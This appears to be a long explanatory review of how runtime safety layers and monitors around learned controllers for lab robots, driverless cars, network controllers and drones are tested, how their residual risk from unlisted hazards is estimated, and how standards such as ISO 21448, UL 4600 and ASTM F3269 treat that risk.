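*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses a language model to translate written safety rules, such as a ban on mixing two chemicals, into monitors that can block or change a simulated laboratory robot's actions. In the main trials, the robot carried out 14 tasks, including pouring and heating liquids. The monitors changed fewer than 0.5 per cent of its actions and logged between 0.2 and 0.6 violations per attempt. The layer seems to have rarely interfered with the robot, but these figures can't establish that the robot was safe, because the layer logged the violations itself.

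Yang and colleagues' headline result is that unsafe events fell from 39.5 to 23.8 per cent. Both figures come from robots with monitors, the first with a basic translation model and the second with an improved one. The fall therefore reflects the effect of better translation and doesn't show how much safer the robot is with a layer than without one.

One controlled test of pouring compared the robot with and without the layer. Violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt. The main text describes the violation check as independent of the layer, but according to the appendix, it replayed each attempt through the same kind of compiled monitors that the layer uses. The check therefore measured both versions of the robot the same way, but it missed any danger for which no monitor exists. Collisions, which were counted separately, fell from 1.9 to 0.5 per attempt. This is better evidence that the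 layer prevented harm, though only for one task and a controller that usually failed at it.

Yang and colleagues used a different test to count misses that the robot's log would not have shown. They wrote 100 scenarios, 70 of them unsafe, and labeled each one in advance. Sixteen of the unsafe scenarios needed a type of monitor that the software didn't have, such as one that tracks the heat from a chemical reaction. Every version of the software missed all 16, including one that used rules translated by people. The improved automatic version caught 41 of the 70 and missed 29. The human translation caught 13 of those 29, so better translation could at most reduce the misses to 16.

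### What a test should report

Five figures cover most of what a reader needs to know about a layer, which a single percentage can't describe. The first two are the number of demands and the number of harms averted, which are 20 and 12 for the delivery robot. The third is the number of misses, sorted by cause: no rule for the hazard, a rule that received a wrong estimate, an alarm that came too late, or a backup action that failed. Three of the robot's eight misses were late alarms, and its developers would have to investigate whether the other five came from a missing rule or a missed detection. The fourth is the number of false interventions, including any that caused harm. The robot had 10, one of which caused a crash. The fifth is the amount of operation lost, which was 10 deliveries.

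None of the four tests in the table below provides the whole set.

| Figure | Dario and colleagues | Vitelli and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues, staged emergencies | Yang and colleagues, 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demands | Yes | As a rate | Yes | Yes |
| Averted harms | Errors only | As a rate | Yes | Yes |
| Misses by cause | No | Described, not counted | No | Yes |
| False interventions | Yes | No | No | Yes |
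| Lost operation | Images only | Slow driving | No | No |

The figures should be counts, reported with the distance or number of cases they came from. "12 of 20" and "1,200 of 2,000" are both 60 per cent, but the first is compatible with true coverage from about 36 to 81 per cent. Counts also let someone else recalculate the result for a different mix of hazards, which nobody can do from a 95 per cent reduction alone. A report also needs a baseline. In the laboratory scenarios, Yang and colleagues credit a robot with no safety layer with 7 of the 70 catches, and the paper doesn't explain why. If those 7 scenarios would have ended harmlessly anyway, the improved version averted at most 34 harms, although its published score is 41.

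## Estimating risk from hazards nobody has listed

The tests in the previous section contained only hazards that someone had thought of. Cars in traffic also meet hazards that nobody anticipated. Engineers can't write a test for a hazard they haven't imagined, but they can sometimes estimate how often new hazards will turn up from how often they have turned up so far.

The automotive standard ISO 21448 deals with harm that occurs although nothing has broken. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the standard covers two causes, incomplete requirements and technical limitations. A braking layer with no rule for cyclists, for example, has incomplete requirements. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether they make the system behave dangerously. The table gives an example of each combination for an imaginary car.

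| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A stopped car on a dry, straight road, for which the car brakes | A cyclist from a side path, for whom the layer has no rule |
| Unknown | A carnival float, which the car would pass safely | A mattress on the road, which the car would take for a shadow |

If a test driver comes across a mattress on the road, that scenario moves from unknown to known, but the car is no safer. The scenario becomes non-hazardous only when engineers add a rule, improve the detector or keep the car off such roads, and a further test can then confirm that the change worked. Retraining the controller can make a familiar scenario hazardous again.

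*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of each area represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. A team could resolve a thousand hazardous scenarios and hardly change the accident rate if all of them were very rare. Under the standard, the team therefore also evaluates whether the chance of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is small enough. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk but does not supply the number of hazardous scenarios or their probabilities.

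### Covering a list of conditions

Many teams start by listing the conditions in the operational design domain and checking that their tests include them. Scenario coverage is the share of listed scenarios that the tests include, and combinatorial coverage is the same measure for combinations of conditions.

*A Tutorial on Sim-ATAV* (2019), a guide to a simulation tool, has an example with a car and a pedestrian. The car has four possible starting speeds and three starting positions, and the pedestrian has four speeds, which makes 48 combinations. Sixteen tests are enough to include every pair of values at least once, but they leave out 32 combinations, such as the fastest car at the middle position with the fastest pedestrian. A car that fails only in that case would pass all sixteen tests.

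The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, darkness and roadworks, have just over a million combinations (2²⁰), but eight well-chosen tests can include every pair. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90 per cent of software failures, though it warns that a fault may need more. The test tool in *ComOpT* (2021) used such combinations to find simulated scenes in which Baidu's Apollo driving software hit crossing pedestrians or could not complete a simple right turn.

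Full coverage still means covering only the conditions on the list. In the pedestrian example, the sixteen tests cover all 40 pairs of values. Suppose they all took place with the sun high, because nobody had thought of glare. If an engineer now adds "sun high" and "sun low" to the list, there are 62 pairs, and the same tests cover 51 of them, or 82 per cent. The engineer could not have detected the missing condition from the earlier figure of 100 per cent.

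Coverage also doesn't account for how common each condition is, so the failure rate in the tests still depends on the mix of cases, as it did in the staged emergencies. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes assigning a probability to each listed condition and drawing tests in proportion. This makes the results meaningful for the listed conditions, but the method assigns no probability to conditions nobody has listed.

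### The chance that the next event is new

The Good–Turing estimate, a method from the 1950s named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, avoids this problem by using the record of past surprises. If a company has recorded 1,000 unexpected events on the road, and 40 of them are of kinds that occurred exactly once, the estimated chance that the next unexpected event will be of a new kind is 40/1,000, or 4 per cent.

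This is because 40 of the 1,000 events in the record are each the only one of their kind, so 4 per cent of the events would have been new to someone who had seen the other 999. The next event follows 1,000 events instead of 999, which makes almost no difference, so its chance of being a new kind can also be estimated at about 4 per cent.

The 4 per cent is the chance that any one unexpected event is of a new kind, and a new kind of event need not be harmful. If the cars record one unexpected event every 50 kilometres, they will meet a new kind about every 1,250 kilometres. If 1 in 200 first encounters with a new kind ends in harm, hazards missing from the record will cause about one harm per 250,000 kilometres. The 4 per cent comes from counting events, but the 1 in 200 has to be estimated from earlier surprises, which may have been milder than the next one.

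Good–Turing can also show whether finding and fixing hazards is reducing the risk by much. Two cars might each average one hazardous event per million kilometres. The first has 10 kinds of hazard, each occurring once per 10 million kilometres, and the second has 1,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion. After 10 million kilometres, each car has had about 10 events. The first car's engineers have probably seen about six of its ten kinds, and fixing those removes about 63 per cent of the risk. The second car's engineers have probably seen ten kinds, and fixing them removes about 1 per cent. Good–Turing distinguishes the two cars by the share of events whose kind has been seen only once, which is about 37 per cent for the first car and nearly 100 per cent for the second.

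*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that real roads may resemble the second case. If they do, finding enough of the unknown hazards before deployment may cost more than any company can pay, even when all the evidence on known hazards looks good.

### When Good–Turing misleads

The estimate assumes that events are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. The distribution changes when the cars move to a new city, the controller is retrained or winter arrives. Events that arrive in clusters are not independent. If one street festival produces ten nearly identical reports, that kind of event has a count of ten, although the cars have met only one festival. Such clusters reduce the number of kinds seen exactly once, so the estimate comes out too low.

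Even under ideal conditions, 1,000 events give only a rough estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimator's worst-case average squared error at about 0.62/n, which means a typical error of 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 events. That error is tolerable if the true figure is 40 per cent but too large if it is 4 per cent, although the error is usually smaller when few kinds of event occur only once.

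Very rare kinds of event pose a more basic problem. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator can estimate the unseen probability to within a given percentage of its true value for every possible distribution. The Good–Turing estimate, for example, is zero if no kind occurs exactly once in the record. But a kind that makes up 1 in 1,000 events has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a record of 1,000, so the true unseen probability could easily be 0.1 per cent. If the cars meet one event every 50 kilometres, they would then meet something new every 50,000 kilometres on average.

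The result also depends on what counts as a kind. "Car cuts in" may be one kind, or dozens if the engineers separate lorries from cars and dusk from daylight. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows how much this matters, using data from motion sensors that people wore during everyday activities. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to the definition increased the number of kinds from 14 to 78. With a still finer definition, about 95 per cent of the data belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples.

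That 95 per cent is weaker evidence about unseen situations than it appears. Pal and colleagues present their measure as a Good–Turing method, but they calculated the results from each kind's share of the recorded data. In that calculation, a kind nobody recorded counts as zero. In one of their datasets, the five-second samples overlapped by half and came from only two people, so they were far from independent. The effect of finer definitions is still real. Engineers should fix the definition of a kind before they count, and choose it so that events of one kind call for the same response from the safety layer.

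### What driving without harm can show

If a fleet has had no harmful accidents, there are none to sort into kinds, but the distance it has driven is still evidence about its rate of harm. If the true rate is r harms per kilometre, the probability of none in n kilometres is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. After n kilometres without harm, we can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

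To show that it causes fewer than one harm per 100 million kilometres, the fleet has to drive about 300 million kilometres without causing any. A thousand cars that each cover 60,000 kilometres a year would take five years to drive that far. If one harm occurs, the fleet has to drive about 474 million kilometres to support the same claim.

ISO 21448 has an appendix that uses the same formula, as Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain. The formula rests on several assumptions:

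- The rate stays constant throughout the test, so neither the car nor its surroundings may change.
- One harm does not make another more or less likely.
- The test routes represent the roads and conditions of later use.

An update to the controller breaks the first assumption, and few companies would leave their software unchanged for five years. The third assumption can fail even if the car is unchanged. If 1 per cent of the 300 million kilometres were in snow, the fleet has only 3 million kilometres of evidence about snow, which supports a claim of fewer than one harm per million kilometres in those conditions. A customer driving in mountain snow could rely only on that claim, which is a hundred times weaker than the one for all conditions.

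The test also fails many cars that meet the limit. A car with half the permitted rate has only a 22 per cent chance of completing the 300 million kilometres without harm, and even one with a tenth of the permitted rate fails about a quarter of the time. Betschinske and colleagues add that a company that has chosen this test can't simply extend it after a failure, because repeated extensions would let too many bad systems pass.

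### Shortening the distance

The example in ISO 21448 concerns a safety layer, an emergency brake that sometimes brakes unnecessarily. The appendix derives an acceptable rate of harm from how often human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Because a false braking doesn't always injure someone, the standard allows engineers to divide that rate by the chance that a false braking causes harm, which gives an acceptable rate of false braking.

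Suppose society accepts one injury from false braking per 100 million kilometres. If another car is close behind in half of the cases, its driver fails to avoid a collision in a tenth of those, and a fifth of the collisions injure someone, then one in 100 false brakings causes an injury. The brake may then act falsely once per million kilometres, and 3 million kilometres without a false braking are enough to show that it meets this limit.

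The shorter test depends partly on the three fractions being accurate. If following drivers fail to avoid a fifth of the collisions instead of a tenth, a brake that exactly meets the new limit injures twice as many people as planned. Betschinske and colleagues note that the calculation doesn't account for uncertainty in each fraction. They reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving, in work funded by the car supplier Continental, and found that all had serious gaps and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

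This method is also limited to hazards that engineers have listed. It works for false braking because they know what to count, but they cannot divide the path from a hazard to an injury into steps if they have not imagined the hazard.

### Searching for failures and writing rules against them

Engineers can search for failures instead of waiting for them to occur. The search should run with the safety layer switched on, because the failures that matter are those that get past it. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) presents REGUARD, a program that repeats this search and writes new rules after each round.

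They applied it to three learned controllers for computer networks. Sage sets how fast a computer sends data, Pensieve picks the quality of streamed video, and Park distributes jobs among servers. Failures in these controllers make service slow or poor but do not injure anyone, so the results are evidence about the search method, not about physical safety.

REGUARD searches for the largest avoidable gap, the difference between the learned controller's performance and that of the best of several conventional programs under identical conditions. A search for the lowest performance would mostly find network outages in which every controller fails. In one scenario that REGUARD found, a fast link occasionally lost data, and the learned controller Sage slowed down so sharply that its performance was 94 per cent lower than a conventional program's.

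In each round, a second learned program varies the network conditions, within limits that the operator sets, and earns a reward for every large gap it finds. REGUARD then compares the two controllers' decisions step by step to identify the states in which the learned one was too aggressive or too cautious, and turns these states into written rules with thresholds. The next round searches for failures of the controller with its new rules, and REGUARD relearns the whole set of rules from all the failures found so far.

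For example, when a stream of small jobs followed a few large ones, Park sent 97 per cent of the small jobs to slow servers while fast servers stood idle. One learned rule raises an alarm if a small job arrives while a particular slow server has a backlog and a particular fast server has room. Other rules list the servers that Park may use, and REGUARD picks the server from that list that Park rates highest.

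The first round removed between 79 and 85 per cent of the gap in the hardest scenarios, and normal performance improved slightly. The table gives the average gap in the scenarios the search found before and after three rounds. The Pensieve figures are on a logarithmic scale.

| Controller | Normal conditions | Search before protection | Search after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 1.7% | 63.8% | 3.8% |
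| Park | 0.3% | 33.5% | 2.4% |
| Pensieve (log scale) | 1.09 | 4.84 | 1.24 |

Elsewhere the paper gives Park's starting gap as 43.5 per cent, without explaining the difference. The improvement is very large on either figure. The rules did less well in some scenarios from other search programs. In scenarios from one of these programs, Indago, the rules removed only 22 per cent of Pensieve's gap and 36 per cent of Park's after the first round, though these gaps started much smaller.

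### Why an empty search does not limit the risk

A search that finds a large gap proves that the worst gap is at least that large. It doesn't work in the other direction. Hè and colleagues prove that

worst gap ≤ gap found + ε + δ,

where ε is how far the search fell short of the best result it could have achieved, and δ is how far the conventional programs fell short of the best possible comparison in the worst scenario. If a search finds a gap of 4 per cent and both errors are 1 per cent, the worst gap is at most 6 per cent. But if the search overlooked an entire type of failure, ε could be 60 per cent, and the search itself would give no sign of it. Hè and colleagues state that their theorem is conditional and do not claim that any particular search algorithm keeps ε small.

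The calculation excludes scenarios outside the operator's limits. If the operator caps data loss at 0.01 per cent, the search doesn't cover what happens at 1 per cent. Similarly, a driving simulator that doesn't include mattresses can't generate a scenario with one on the road. The problem of unlisted conditions remains because someone still has to decide what the search may vary.

Even a perfect search would find the worst case but not its probability. Random sampling can put a bound on the failure rate. If engineers draw 100,000 scenarios at random from real conditions and none fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. A directed search finds failures much sooner because it first tries the scenarios that seem most likely to fail, but those scenarios don't represent real driving conditions, so the number of failures can't be converted into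 a rate in this way.

Foretellix's *Estimating the residual risk of ADAS / AV*, a blog post from a company that sells tests for automated driving, suggests a rough way to estimate residual risk from recently found bugs. Engineers search until they find few new bugs, then estimate how much harm each bug from the last two weeks would have caused if it had stayed in the car. They add up these estimates and multiply the total by a safety factor. The post acknowledges that this depends on human judgement. The method also assumes that the bugs still in the car resemble the last ones found, but the discovery rate may have fallen only because this kind of search has found all the bugs it can. Engineers could check for this with little effort by switching to a different search method and seeing whether the rate jumps.

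### Who judges the remainder acceptable

Some risk is left after all of this, and a company has to decide whether to release the system anyway. Under ISO 21448, the company sets acceptance criteria for the residual risk before it chooses its tests. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard lists principles for deriving a numerical criterion, such as reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable, or preventing more harm than the system causes. It doesn't set the number itself. After release, the company has to monitor the cars in use and check whether its estimate of the residual risk was right.

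UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, bases the decision on a safety case, which is a written argument that the system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds in service. A safety case might claim that the car notices crossing cyclists in time in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters. If the fleet's recordings contain 5 late detections in the first 1,000, the claim is probably false, and the company can learn this before a car hits anyone.

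An indicator can also count surprises, such as objects that the perception software could not classify or events that match nothing in the hazard list. A rising count is a warning that the list is getting out of date, although it doesn't identify the missing hazard. The recordings used for the count have to come from a source other than the layer's own log, which contains only what its rules detect.

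Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes how the company decides whether to deploy its driverless taxis. Waymo uses twelve criteria because it thinks no single measure is enough, and internal boards check that the residual risk stays within targets set in advance. Waymo then compares its predictions with data from the road. The post does not give the targets, so readers can't tell from it how strict they are.

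The EU's AI Act also sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk of a high-risk system, "is judged to be acceptable". Providers must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. They must analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks at the start, and evaluate other risks using data they gather after the system is on the market. For a hazard nobody could reasonably have foreseen, the law therefore relies mainly on someone noticing it in use.

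As of October 2026, these duties do not yet apply. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists individually, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the later date covers products in section A of the Act's first annex, so Article 9 does not necessarily apply directly to every machine with a learned controller.

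### Are numerical targets worth setting?

A regulator can compare a claim such as "fewer than one serious injury per 100 million kilometres" with the record of human drivers, and later accidents could disprove it. "Acceptably safe" is much harder to disprove, and a company under pressure to release can stretch its meaning. Deriving the number also exposes assumptions, such as how often a following driver fails to stop when the car brakes unnecessarily.

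The objection is that nobody can measure rates this low before release. Demonstrating a rate of one harm per 100 million kilometres would take 300 million kilometres of driving, during which neither the car nor the roads could change. Methods that need less driving rely on fractions, definitions and simulators, and the error in any of these can be larger than the target rate. People who would have questioned the claim in words may then accept it because it is stated as a precise figure.

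This is a strong objection to using a target as proof of safety, but showing that a fleet misses a target takes much less evidence than showing that it meets one. If a fleet just meets the target of one harm per 100 million kilometres, the chance of two or more harms in its first 30 million is under 4 per cent. If its true rate is ten times the target, that chance is 80 per cent. Two harms in the first 30 million kilometres would therefore be good grounds for stopping the fleet, and that distance is only a tenth of what is needed to confirm the target.

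A fleet that drives 10 million kilometres a year needs three years to cover the required 30 million kilometres, and its software will probably change many times in that period. No single version will have driven far enough to show whether it meets the target. However, the company can add up the harms across all versions and test whether its process for approving new ones meets the target, which is arguably what a regulator most needs to know about a system that keeps changing.

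## Design principles for open-ended environments

An environment is open-ended if nobody can list its relevant hazards in advance. A fenced factory cell with one robot arm is nearly closed, because engineers control what enters it. A city street is open-ended, since a sofa can fall off a lorry or a police officer can wave traffic through a red light. A written rule works only for hazards, or types of hazard, that someone has thought of. Developers therefore disagree about whether the layer around a learned controller should consist of fixed rules, a second learned component that judges the controller's plans, or both. Some instead put most of their effort into the controller and question how much a handwritten layer adds.

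### The case for one learned driver

Wayve, a London company, trains a single network to turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. Its engineers believe that heavily programmed safety software makes a learned driver less safe in unusual situations, because rules for such situations are hard to write. In TimesLIVE's *The startup teaching cars to drive like humans, not computers* (2026), Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice-president of AI, argues that the safety logic of a programmed system "becomes brittle" when something unpredictable happens. He says human drivers become more careful when they don't know what comes next. A network that has learned the same caution might slow down for a sofa even if it has never seen one, whereas an emergency brake with rules only for vehicles and pedestrians would not react.

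Fixed responses can do harm in situations their designers did not foresee, as the Cruise pullover did. Handwritten categories also discard information. For this reason, even Waymo, which argues for a separate safety layer, has replaced many specialised modules with a few large models.

If Wayve's network mistakes a sofa for a shadow, nothing else stops the car. The system produces a map of safe paths, but according to TimesLIVE, that map comes from the same engine that drives the car. It is also hard to work out why such a network chose a particular path. Nissan, which plans to use the system in a van in Japan by March 2028, is still assessing Wayve's approach to safety.

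Road evidence is scarce so far. Wayve has launched rides in London with Uber, with a human supervisor in each car (Wayve, 2026). *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London* (Ziady, 2026) reports that Wayve wants to use these rides to build a safety case for removing the supervisors, and that it planned to start with "dozens, not hundreds" of cars. Fifty cars each driving 60,000 kilometres a year would need 100 years to cover the 300 million kilometres in the earlier example. The supervisors' interventions will provide evidence much sooner, but mainly about demands that a person in the car can recognise.

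Tesla, which also uses an end-to-end network, has gone further by offering paid rides in a few driverless cars in Austin. It closed the launch to the press and public, according to The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi*.

### The case for a separate check

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that the company tried purely end-to-end systems and they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. He argues that even the best models sometimes produce confident but false output, and that a car can't undo a wrong action the way a chatbot can replace a wrong answer.

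Rare errors become almost certain over enough distance. A network that makes a fatal mistake on average once every 10 million kilometres would have about a 90 per cent chance of completing a million test kilometres without one. Over the 200 million miles (about 320 million kilometres) Waymo has driven without a human driver, the same network would make about 32 such mistakes.

Axios points out that Waymo would benefit commercially if regulators adopted the standards it favours, since it has a long head start in testing. That doesn't make Waymo's argument wrong, but the company has not backed it with a comparison of its cars with and without the safety layer. Both Waymo and Wayve use end-to-end training, and Wayve's network identifies safe paths. They differ mainly over whether a component outside the driving network should be able to reject the network's plan.

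### What Waymo and NVIDIA say they deploy

In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described a separate validation layer that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer blocks paths that break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo calls it "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning and techniques inspired by generative AI, so it is not simply a set of handwritten rules. The limits may be fixed, but the car has to estimate whether a path will break them. A rule against hitting cyclists, for example, depends on predicting where each cyclist will be in two seconds.

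Waymo calls the layer in the car independent, but it may depend on the same model that proposes the car's paths. According to an earlier Waymo post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, one large model produces both the proposed paths and "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals, an object that the model fails to represent could be missing from both the plan and the check.

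NVIDIA supplies the driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes an end-to-end system that does the main driving while a "classical safety stack" runs in parallel and adds redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. This is closer to the original Simplex idea, although NVIDIA does not specify how much of the safety stack engineers wrote by hand. NVIDIA classes the CLA's system as "Level 2++" driver assistance, so the human driver remains part of the safety layer.

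Neither company gives a coverage figure for its safety layer in these accounts. Waymo reports that its cars have fewer than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, but this figure measures the whole car's performance. A strong planner with a weak layer could achieve the same result as a weaker planner with a strong layer.

NVIDIA cites more outside checks. Euro NCAP, which crash-tests cars and rates their safety equipment, gave the CLA its highest overall score of 2025. The inspection company TÜV Rheinland assessed the driving software against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems, and TÜV SÜD, another inspection company, certified NVIDIA's cybersecurity process. None of these checks establishes how often the classical stack catches the end-to-end system's errors. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also describes an inspection laboratory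 that issues certificates to NVIDIA's partners, but NVIDIA runs the laboratory, so it is not an outside check on NVIDIA itself.

A CNN investigation that Ziady mentions found Waymo cars running red lights and driving into oncoming traffic. Traffic law is within the stated scope of Waymo's validation layer. If the layer was active in those cars, the likely cause was a fault, such as a misread traffic light, rather than a missing rule.

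Mercedes has not committed to one side. In September 2026, it signed a production deal to put Wayve's system in future cars within two years, according to *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (Lambert, 2026).

### What a learned monitor gains and loses

A learned monitor can respond to hazards that no rule covers. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. A collision rule would let the car pass because there is enough room, but a vision-language model, trained on both images and text, can recognise the fire and prompt the car to turn round. Waymo says these models are too slow for real-time control and judge distances poorly, so it uses their output to inform the driving software and leaves fast reactions to other components.

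The wider scope makes the monitor harder to verify, because tests can only sample its behaviour. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 3,000 test cases without a miss to show that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 burning vehicles, and another 3,000 for flooded roads. Retraining the monitor can invalidate these results.

A learned monitor also has no written specification of which objects it should recognise. If it ignores a mattress, there may be no answer to whether it is partial or faulty, whereas an investigator can settle that question for a rule-based layer by looking up whether mattresses were in scope.

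Combining a rule-based monitor with a learned one can preserve the rules' guarantees, provided the learned monitor can only reject plans. A plan then has to pass both checks, so a mistake by the learned monitor can't allow anything the rules forbid. The learned monitor must not be able to veto the backup controller's action, or the system could have no permitted action left.

Adding a learned monitor causes more false interventions, so it has to pass the same break-even test as any other change that makes a layer more sensitive.

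### Modular guardrails for robots

Kim and colleagues argue that robots built on foundation models, which are large networks pretrained for many tasks, need several specialised safety modules outside the main network. The paper, which includes co-authors from Amazon and NVIDIA, calls this architecture "necessary". Its argument rests on these premises:

- People will give such robots tasks and surroundings that nobody can list in advance.
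- What counts as safe changes over time and differs between the people a robot works with.
- Training data contain very few catastrophic failures, so a network learns least about the cases that matter most.
- No single known mechanism handles physical limits, sensible decisions and people's expectations together.

Kim and colleagues accept that the first rival approach, training safety into the model itself, improves typical behaviour, but it leaves nothing to block an unsafe action when the training fails to generalise. The other rival approach relies on a single add-on. For example, a collision filter can't recognise a foolish plan, and a language model that reviews plans can't guarantee that the arm will stop in time.

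The proposed design has three main parts. A monitoring layer estimates the risk in what the robot perceives, plans and commands, using extra sensors where possible. A decision gate can reject a plan before the robot starts, then request a new plan or ask the user for clarification. Every command must also pass through an action gate, which can change or block individual movements while the robot carries out the plan.

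The main example is a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A simple decision gate might reject the plan under a rule against hot objects near children, which would leave the robot frozen with the pan in its hand. In the proposed design, the monitoring layer turns the danger into a moving zone around the child that the robot may not enter. The zone has a radius of 1.0 metre because the pan is hot, compared with 0.3 metres for an ordinary collision risk. If the action gate can keep the pan outside the zone, the decision gate lets the robot continue to a more distant surface.

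This works because distance makes a hot pan less dangerous. It would not help if a robot were about to serve nuts to a guest with a nut allergy, since no speed limit or clearance makes that plan safe. The decision gate would have to detect the danger and reject the plan, and if it failed, the action gate could not prevent the harm.

A decision gate that also uses a foundation model may share training data with the model it checks and make the same mistakes. This is the most serious objection, and Kim and colleagues raise it themselves. They want developers to measure the shared risk but don't offer a way to do so. Large models may also respond too slowly, in which case the action gate would have to move the robot cautiously until a response arrived.

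Adding modules also increases false rejections. If five modules each wrongly reject 3 per cent of safe plans, independently of one another, together they reject about 14 per cent. The paper proposes coordinating the modules so that each is strict only where it is most precise. It reports no experiments, and its argument that known alternatives leave gaps is stronger than its claim that modular guardrails are necessary, because a future end-to-end system might close some of those gaps and a modular one might leave others.

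### A learned ranking inside a fixed shield

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, August 2026), from a Chinese robotics company, tests a simpler division of labour. A learned controller suggests up to 16 short sequences of movements. A second network predicts the outcome of each over the next two seconds and ranks them by expected progress and risk. A shield with no learned parts then removes every sequence that fails any of eight tests, including those for collisions, joint limits, tipping over and stopping distance. The robot starts the highest-ranked sequence that remains.

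The learned ranking can choose only among permitted actions. If no action sequence is permitted, the robot tries four responses in order: it stops, backs up along its recent path, searches for new options, and asks a person to take over.

Zhong and colleagues also trained the second network for calibration, so that about 20 per cent of the actions it rates at a 20 per cent risk of collision should lead to one. This reduced the average gap between predicted and actual risk from 14 to 4 percentage points. Without calibration, a threshold such as "reject anything above 10 per cent" has no clear meaning.

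They tested the design in simulation, with 600 attempts at household tasks for each version.

| Version | Task completed | Collision | Robot stuck | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| With shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| With ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| With ranking and shield | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| Random choice with shield | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |

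Most of the reduction in collisions came from the shield. Adding the ranking lowered the collision rate from 4 to 3 per cent, or from about 24 collisions to 18, which could easily be chance. The ranking's clearer benefit was that the robot got stuck about half as often and completed more tasks. In this experiment, the learned ranking mainly restored useful operation that the fixed shield had prevented.

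In the last row, the robot picked at random from sequences that had passed the same eight tests, yet it collided in 7 per cent of attempts. These collisions must have come from something the tests did not capture, or from the fallback responses. With the same shield, the residual risk was more than twice as high under the worst way of choosing among permitted actions as under the best.

Some of the paper's evidence on collision prediction is hard to interpret. The full network missed 14 per cent of collisions at a threshold meant to catch 90 per cent, a difference that testing on different data could explain. But a random predictor should also miss about 10 per cent at such a threshold, and the paper reports that it missed 88 per cent. The collision counts in the table don't depend on this figure.

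Keeping the shield simple makes it fast. On the robot's own computer, the shield took 14 milliseconds, while a full decision typically took 590 milliseconds. If the ranking arrives late, the robot can continue with the controller and shield alone. Zhong and colleagues state that the shield guarantees nothing about dangers outside its model, such as a transparent obstacle that the depth sensor misses.

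### ASTM F3269, a worked standard

Aviation has turned several of these ideas into requirements. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), written mainly for drones, covers aircraft with functions that engineers can't certify in the usual way, including learned autopilots. The safety layer must meet the assurance level set by the aircraft's safety assessment, but the learned controller need not.

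The standard requires designers to calculate where the layer works:

C = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …).

Each R is the set of operating points, such as combinations of height and speed, from which one backup controller can keep the aircraft safe. Each M is the set of points where one monitor can detect misbehaviour. C therefore contains every point with at least one working backup and one working monitor. ASTM calls C the system's coverage, but it is a region, not the probability that the layer averts harm. The designer must ensure that the system operates only inside C.

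Suppose an inspection drone has a parachute that needs 30 metres of height to open, a landing routine that works below 20 metres, and a monitor that works up to 100 metres. C then runs from the ground to 20 metres and from 30 to 100 metres. The drone can't climb to its working height under the learned controller because neither backup works between 20 and 30 metres. The designers need another backup for that gap, or a certified autopilot that flies the drone through it.

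The formula can count a point as covered even if no working monitor is matched with a suitable backup. For example, the only working monitor there may detect a failing motor, while the only working backup is a steep climb that needs that motor. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the working group that drafted the standard, states the condition more carefully, requiring that a monitor be able to trigger a *suitable* backup at each point.

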